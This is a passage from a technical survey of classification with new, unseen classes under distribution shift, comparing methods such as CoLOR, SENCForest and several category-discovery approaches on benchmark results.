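| Average precision: CoLOR | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Open-set classification rate: PULSE | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
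| Open-set classification rate: discriminator | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Open-set classification rate: CoLOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

CoLOR's lead is large only on SUN397. On Amazon Reviews, the two-class version of the unbiased risk estimator had an average precision of 0.51, close to CoLOR's 0.54, and both varied by about 0.18 between runs. On CIFAR-100, PULSE did slightly better than CoLOR on the measure that also counts the known classes.

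Removing the background shift from SUN397 raised the discriminator's average precision from 0.54 to 1.00 and CoLOR's from 0.91 to 0.99. The shift therefore caused the discriminator's failure, and without it this simpler method does as well as CoLOR. Wald and Saria likewise found no advantage for CoNoC when the known classes stayed the same. PULSE scored only 0.20 even without the shift, perhaps partly because it weights labelled and unlabelled data equally, which works badly when new classes are rare.

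Sharing features between the two tasks helped on SUN397, where a version of CoLOR that only looked for new objects had a lower average precision (0.80) than the full version. The better features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, narrowed the gap between methods. With them, the discriminator reached 0.87 and CoLOR 0.95, and the version that only looked for new objects did as well as the full one.

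On CIFAR-100, a method called ZOC had an average precision of 0.74, compared with 0.33 for CoLOR. ZOC uses a pretrained CLIP model and neither of the experiment's two datasets. The comparison is uneven because CoLOR's network was trained from scratch. But a practitioner can choose to start from a pretrained model, and on small everyday photographs that choice mattered far more than how the shift was handled. On SUN397, CoLOR did better than ZOC, which had an average precision of 0.23.

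On SUN397, CoLOR's lead was clearest when the new class's share was below 20%, and the other methods caught up quickly above 30%. Below 1%, all the rival methods failed. Part of the decline in scores at small shares comes from using average precision, because the score expected from random guessing falls with the new class's share.

Results are less regular across the six product categories in Amazon Reviews. CoLOR scored 0.10 higher than the unbiased estimator when the new category was software, but 0.02 lower when it was luxury beauty products, although each category made up 7% of the test data. How much a new category resembles the old ones probably matters as much as its size.

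CoNoC had earlier done well on even rarer groups. Wald and Saria tested it on intensive-care records in which the new patients, such as those with kidney disease, made up between 0.5% and 6% of the test data. It had the highest average precision in 13 of 15 runs. Averaged over the runs, CoNoC's score was 99.5% of the best method's score in the same run, and the discriminator's was 80%.

CoLOR is less reliable for estimating how common the new class is. In five SUN397 runs where about 6% of the test pictures were new, the outputs that step 4 selected flagged between 8% and 18% of them. The 1% limit applies to training pictures, and known pictures from a shifted distribution can cross the threshold more often.

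Users must also choose the limit and the candidate shares. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the limit at 1% throughout and left finding a better way to choose it to future work. When they restricted the candidate shares to between 20% and 45%, average precision for one group of outdoor scenes fell from 0.93 to 0.59. They suggest finding a suitable range by treating some known classes as new beforehand. They also have no theory to explain why shared features help with the known classes.

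The experiments test a mild change, in which the number of bakery photographs, for example, differs between the training and test sets but the photographs look the same. This guarantees support overlap, which a new scanner or camera might violate by producing pictures unlike any in training. Separability did not fully hold on Amazon Reviews, where even a classifier trained with the true labels could not fully separate the new category, but CoLOR still had the best average precision there.

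### Methods that align the two datasets

The open-set domain adaptation methods that PULSE beat also allow the known classes to look different, but without explicit assumptions about what may change. They first align the features of the known classes across the two datasets, then use a heuristic to reject objects from new classes.

The first step is difficult because the network must align winter foxes with summer foxes while leaving out the badgers, which it has not yet identified. If it aligned the whole test set with the labelled set, it would map badgers onto foxes and deer, and the second step could no longer detect the badgers.

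Researchers developed these methods largely on benchmarks such as Office-Home, where images might change from photographs to sketches. Garg and colleagues point out that the data alone do not determine which sketches match which photographs, even though people can see the match. A method can succeed on these benchmarks because its design suits that kind of change, and fail on a different kind.

The SUN397 results support this. BODA, a popular method of this kind, had an average precision of 0.45 for new scenes. With CLIP features, a plain classifier trained only on the labelled data correctly classified 97% of test pictures from known classes, while BODA managed only 75%, so adaptation damaged features that already worked. ANNA, a newer method for images, did better, with an average precision of 0.73, but still scored well below CoLOR.

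### Finding the shifted objects instead

Sometimes a user wants to detect the shift itself. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) starts from labelled ordinary images and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and altered ones, such as AI-generated or corrupted pictures. It treats the altered images as the new class. In the camera example, this user would want the winter foxes flagged, while CoLOR's user wants them accepted. The data could be identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose between them unless the user's goal is specified.

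Their method, S-PUNA, uses features from a pretrained network to mark the unlabelled images closest to the labelled ones as ordinary and the farthest as altered. It then repeatedly adds images to each group according to their distance from both. It stops when a measure of the variety within the altered group levels off, because further additions to that group would probably be ordinary images. Finally, it trains a classifier on the two groups. Gabetni and colleagues report results close to those of training with full labels.

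They argue that the usual risk estimate becomes unstable when ordinary and altered images overlap heavily. Their own bound supports a slightly different conclusion. For two equally common groups, the lowest achievable error is

½ × (1 − total variation distance),

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Overlap raises this floor, but it leaves the part of the bound that comes from limited data unchanged. For summer and winter foxes the distance is 0.3, so nobody could tell which coat a fox has from its cell alone with an error below 35%. Better features might lower that floor, and S-PUNA's pretrained features may account for much of its success.

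### What unlabelled test data can identify

Two other papers from 2026 study the limits of unlabelled data when no new class appears. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* assumes that the change in the joint distribution of objects and labels follows a formula with a few unknown numbers. Even then, different values of those numbers can produce the same distribution of test inputs. If foxes and deer looked identical, for example, no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal a change in their proportions. Adding a penalty to the training objective would select one of the possible sets of values, but it would not make that set more likely to be correct.

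Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The set should contain the right label for, say, 90% of the objects in every class. They prove that if the known classes can change without restriction, labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled test data do not determine how large these sets must be. Returning every label for every object always meets this target, but it is useless. Any rule that meets the target however the classes change must return larger sets than necessary in some cases.

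Their remedy is to label some test objects. To reach 90% in every class with 95% confidence, without falling back on a rule that always includes a class, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled test objects per class when there are two classes and at least 79 per class when there are 100. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Sampling test objects at random also requires more labels, because finding 42 examples of a class that makes up 1% of the data takes about 4,200 labelled objects on average.

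## Several new classes, arriving over time

The methods described so far learn from one batch of unlabelled data and give everything unfamiliar the single label "new". New classes often arrive one after another, and users may want to tell them apart. In the wood where the camera is, for example, badgers might move in during spring and raccoon dogs in autumn.

Grouping several new classes under one label does not by itself invalidate the estimators, because the class-shift condition allows any new distribution, including a mixture. But the combined class can violate irreducibility even when each class in it satisfies it. Suppose one new species looks exactly like foxes, another looks exactly like deer, and the two are equally common. The estimate of θ would be correct if only one of them appeared. Together, their proportions across the cells are (0.40, 0.20, 0.40, 0), the same as in the labelled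 data, so they could not be detected by comparing the two datasets.

### A forest for streaming data

In a data stream, objects arrive one at a time. The classifier must answer at once and cannot store everything it has seen. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016), in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*, present SENCForest, which needs no labels after its initial training. It works as follows:

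1. Grow 100 trees with random splits, as in an isolation forest, each from 200 randomly chosen labelled examples. A branch stops when it holds fewer than ten examples.
2. In each tree, separate the leaves that took few splits to reach, where unusual objects tend to land, from those that took many.
3. In each leaf of the first kind, draw a ball around the training examples, centred on their average and just large enough to contain them all. An object that lands in the leaf but outside the ball counts as new.
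4. For any other object, return the most common class in its leaf. The forest's answer is the majority vote of its trees.
5. Store every object that the forest labels "new" in a buffer. When the buffer holds 250 objects, treat them all as one new class and grow new branches from the leaves they fall into.

The ball separates an odd-looking fox from something much further away. Like other boundaries drawn from labelled data alone, it can detect badgers in cell 4 but provides no basis for rejecting those in cell 2.

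SENCForest discards its training data, so in step 5 it replaces the old examples in each leaf with copies of their average. To limit memory, it starts a new forest after every three new classes and retires forests it no longer uses. If a class returned after its forest had been retired, as an animal that appears only in summer might, SENCForest would treat it as new again.

Mu and colleagues tested SENCForest on five datasets. Each stream began with two known classes, and two new ones arrived in turn. SENCForest detected new classes best on all five, although its lead over LACU-SVM on MNIST and over a method called ECSMiner on forest data was not statistically significant. The competing methods that updated their models received true labels at each update, but SENCForest did not. In a longer stream of digits with twelve arrivals, SENCForest largely maintained its accuracy, while LACU-SVM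 and ECSMiner became less accurate.

### Known objects in the buffer

Step 5 assumes that everything in the buffer is new. If the camera's detector uses the best rule and flags cells 2 and 4, about 58 of the 250 buffered pictures would show foxes or deer, and the update would mislabel them as the new species.

This problem is much worse when the new class is rare. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, if the new class made up 1% of the stream, only about 42 of the 250 buffered objects would belong to it. With no new class at all, false alarms would fill the buffer after about 5,000 objects, and SENCForest would create a class containing only foxes and deer. The tests by Mu and colleagues avoided this problem because the new class made up a third of the stream at first and a quarter later.

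Mu and colleagues argue that an update leaves predictions for known classes unchanged, because the copies that replace the old examples stay together in one leaf. This is true only at the point where those copies sit. A real fox elsewhere in the old leaf can land in a branch that contains only buffered pictures, and the forest will then label it as the new class. Later updates would build on that mistake, as with the camera's self-training.

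On the long stream, these errors reduced accuracy. It improved when Mu and colleagues supplied true labels for half of the buffer, and improved further when they supplied all of them. They left gradual changes in the known classes to future work, so foxes that look different in winter could fill the buffer as easily as badgers.

### When last month's mixture is out of date

SENCForest doesn't estimate θ, whereas EULAC and LACForest depend on an estimate made from a batch of unlabelled data, which soon goes out of date in a stream.

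Suppose badgers arrive in August and immediately make up 40% of the animals. If the operators pool equal numbers of pictures from June, July and August, badgers are only 13% of the pool. The best rule for the pool labels cell 2 "fox", and in August its error is 0.22 instead of 0.12. The estimate of θ may be exactly right for the pool and still wrong for August.

A shorter window follows changes faster but contains less data. With 1,000 labelled pictures, cutting the test pictures from 1,000 to 250 raises the standard error of the estimated share from about 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points. For a rare new class, there may be no window that is both recent enough and large enough.

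### Grouping new objects by similarity

Novel class discovery sorts unlabelled objects from new classes into groups, using labelled examples of other classes as a guide. Generalised category discovery does this when the unlabelled data also contain known classes, which makes it the natural extension of learning with augmented classes. A simple method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the known classes, so that pictures of the same class get similar features.
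2. Use the network to compute features for the unlabelled pictures.
3. Group them with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each picture to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats.

This works only if the features that separate known classes also separate new ones. In *Active Generalized Category Discovery*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to that of a child who has learned to tell cats from dogs by their outlines and then confuses zebras with horses. Similarly, if badgers and raccoon dogs both fell only in cell 4, no grouping based on the camera's feature could separate them.

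Someone must also supply k or estimate it. A common approach tries several values and keeps the one whose groups best match the classes of the labelled examples. This assumes that the user wants the new classes to be as broad as the known ones. Sometimes k has no agreed value. Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) point out in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* that even experts disagree about how many distinct behaviours a mouse has.

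Many newer methods replace k-means with a network that has one output for each class. The known outputs learn from labels, and the new outputs learn from weaker signals, such as the requirement that two distorted copies of a picture get the same answer. These networks tend to assign new objects to known classes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, counter this with a penalty that keeps the average probability of the known outputs close to an estimate of the known share, θ. If all classes are equally large, the estimate can be found by counting. In their CIFAR-10 data, five of the ten classes are known, and 12,500 of the 25,000 pictures in those five classes have labels. The other 12,500 make up a third of the 37,500 unlabelled pictures.

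Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring these methods. The standard score matches groups to true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. That is reasonable for new groups, which have no names, but the outputs for known classes already have names. In one illustration, the output for a known class receives 7 objects of that class and 46 of a new one, while the output for the new class receives 5 new objects and 44 known ones. Only 12 predictions are correct, but the standard score swaps the two names and counts 90 as correct.

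Their corrected score keeps the labels of the known outputs fixed and matches only the new outputs. The table gives both scores, in percent, for GET, which uses features from CLIP.

| Dataset | Known classes | New classes, corrected | New classes, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
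| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 92.3 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 67.7 | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| Herbarium 19 (683 plant species) | 78.5 | 17.1 | 41.1 |

Discovery works well for a modest number of clearly different classes and badly for hundreds of similar ones. The standard score also overstates results most where discovery is hardest. The largest gap, 25.6 points, was for another method on the plant species.

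### How many known classes are enough

Sarkar and colleagues studied this question with simple drawings in which they controlled every feature. Most came from dSprites, a set of small shapes with 40 possible orientations and 32 positions along each axis. One feature, such as orientation, defined the classes, while others varied or stayed fixed. Another set contained 20 shapes between a square and a circle. They varied the numbers of known and new classes across twelve such designs.

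For each combination, they trained an image network (ResNet-18) on the known classes and ran k-means on its features. Accuracy generally rose with the number of known classes, quickly at first and then very little. Once accuracy levelled off, k-means grouped new classes almost perfectly if they lay between known ones, such as an orientation between two familiar orientations. Accuracy levelled off lower for new classes outside the known range. A larger network was not consistently better.

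The number of classes at which accuracy levelled off differed between designs, and accuracy on the shapes between square and circle had not levelled off at all, so the study doesn't give a number that is enough in general. On the CUB bird photographs, more known species and fewer new ones again helped, but new species from familiar families were not consistently easier than those from unfamiliar families.

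The conditions were also favourable, because all classes were equally common and k-means received the true number of groups, so a real project would probably need more known classes. The choice of labelled classes matters too. *Labeled Data Selection for Category Discovery* (2024) reports significantly better discovery from choosing the labelled set automatically, without changing the discovery method.

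### Discovering classes during use

On-the-fly category discovery groups objects that arrive in a stream. As *PACO* (2026) defines it, the system must classify each object on arrival, without access to later objects or a second pass.

Early methods turned each picture's features into a short binary code and used the codes to define classes, so small differences between pictures of one species produced separate classes. On the 200 bird species, one such method, SMILE, produced 2,910 classes with 64-bit codes and 924 with 16-bit codes. *Adaptive Gaussian Expansion for On-the-fly Category Discovery* also finds that such methods severely overestimate the number of classes.

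Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *TALON*, drop the codes and compare features directly. Each class has a prototype, the average of its features. If a picture's similarity to the nearest prototype is at least 0.7, it joins that class. Otherwise it starts a new one. After each batch of 64 pictures, the method moves the prototypes towards the pictures that joined them, then adjusts the network to make more confident predictions. A prototype moves by a fraction

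η × (average similarity) × n/(n + κ),

where n is the number of pictures that joined and η and κ are settings. For new classes η is 0.3 and κ is 8, so with an average similarity of 0.8, eight pictures move the prototype 12% of the way and a single picture moves it less than 3%. One odd picture therefore has little influence.

TALON found 153 groups among the 200 bird species and 299 among the 196 car models. The updates during use may matter less than the paper's title suggests. On birds, using CLIP features, the full method was 37.8% accurate on new species, and a version without the updates or the special training was 37.9% accurate. On cars, the full method was better, at 43.6% against 38.6%.

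Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, replace the fixed cut-off with a comparison of probabilities. For a picture with features x, the method picks the largest of

n_k × p(x | class k), for each existing class k, and α × p(x | new class).

Here n_k is the number of pictures already in class k, and p measures how typical x is of a class. The typical spread of the known classes determines what a new class could look like. The constant α is 10⁻⁹, so x goes to an existing class with 500 members rather than a new class unless it is 5 × 10¹¹ times as typical of the new class as of the existing one. With 768 features such ratios can be enormous, so this threshold is less extreme than it sounds. As a class gains members, the method also estimates its shape more precisely.

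Updating the class descriptions during use matters a great deal for new classes, because each one starts from a single picture. When Gu and colleagues froze the descriptions, accuracy on new bird species fell from 51.6% to 27.0%, while accuracy on known species fell only from 57.2% to 53.6%. The method ended with 175 groups for the 200 bird species and 177 for the 196 car classes.

The next table compares the two methods' accuracy, in percent, when both start from DINO, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures.

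| Dataset | TALON: known | TALON: new | DP-BOA: known | DP-BOA: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 75.0 | 32.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 12.7 |
| CUB birds | 63.5 | 33.6 | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 68.1 | 22.0 | 58.8 | 19.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 58.5 | 74.8 | 63.6 | 56.6 |

Neither method scores higher throughout. The ImageNet-100 row is the least reliable, because the two papers report very different figures there for the same earlier method, and because DINO had already been trained on images of the "new" classes. Both papers also match groups to classes over the whole test set, so their scores for new classes may be too high, for the reason Wang and colleagues give.

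Test-time discovery has nearly the same goal but puts more weight on preserving accuracy on the known classes. *Test-Time Discovery via Hashing Memory* (2025) keeps the network fixed and stores the features of suspected new objects. *DAA*, by Liu, Lyu and colleagues, adds a small trainable module and cleans the memory. Every few batches, it reclassifies some of the stored objects and discards any that now look known, a check that SENCForest's buffer lacks.

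Liu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100 with 70 known and 30 new classes. Accuracy on known classes was 80.8% with their method and 79.2% with the fixed network. With their method, an average of 32% of a new class's pictures ended up in the same group, and 46% of a group's pictures came from the same class. With the fixed network, the corresponding figures were 21% and 57%, so its groups were purer but each contained a smaller share of a class.

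Updating the network without the added module or the cleaning step reduced accuracy on known classes by 12.6 points over the stream, compared with 3.5 points for the full method. Removing the limit on the number of groups raised their purity to 90%, because small groups tend to be pure, but it also increased the drop in accuracy on known classes to 11.1 points.

### What a person adds

A grouping method returns numbered groups, so a person has to name them. A person also has to decide whether a group is a new species or a known one that looks different, since foxes in winter coats can form as tight a group as badgers. Similarly, a doctor should confirm that a group of patients has a new disease before a hospital acts on that conclusion.

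Checking a buffer takes little work. If 23% of the camera's buffered pictures show foxes or deer, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A rarer second species takes more checking. If raccoon dogs are 5% of the buffer, the operators need to look at about 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one. SENCForest worked about as well when two new classes arrived together and it treated them as one class, but Mu and colleagues recommend grouping the buffer before the update if the difference between them matters.

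Labels can also improve the grouping. When Ma and colleagues started with few labelled examples, accuracy on new classes trailed accuracy on known ones by 29 points on ImageNet-100 and 33 on Stanford Cars. They then had the system choose pictures for a person to label. It picked equal numbers from each predicted new class, taking confident cases at first and uncertain ones once the groups had stabilised. Because the network numbers its groups arbitrarily, the system had to convert each label to the network's numbering before training on it.

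Ma and colleagues found that 500 extra labels raised accuracy on new bird species by 25.5 points and on new aircraft models by 23.5, measured on separate test pictures. The 500 labels averaged only 2.5 per bird species and 5 per aircraft model, but they nearly doubled the birds' training set, which started with just 599 labels.

The same idea works when data arrive in a stream. Banerjee and Biswas (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Representation and Lightweight Active Learning for On-the-Fly Category Discovery*, request occasional labels to correct errors during long use. Gu and colleagues found that this system still split the 196 car models into 447 groups, so someone would have to merge many of them by hand.
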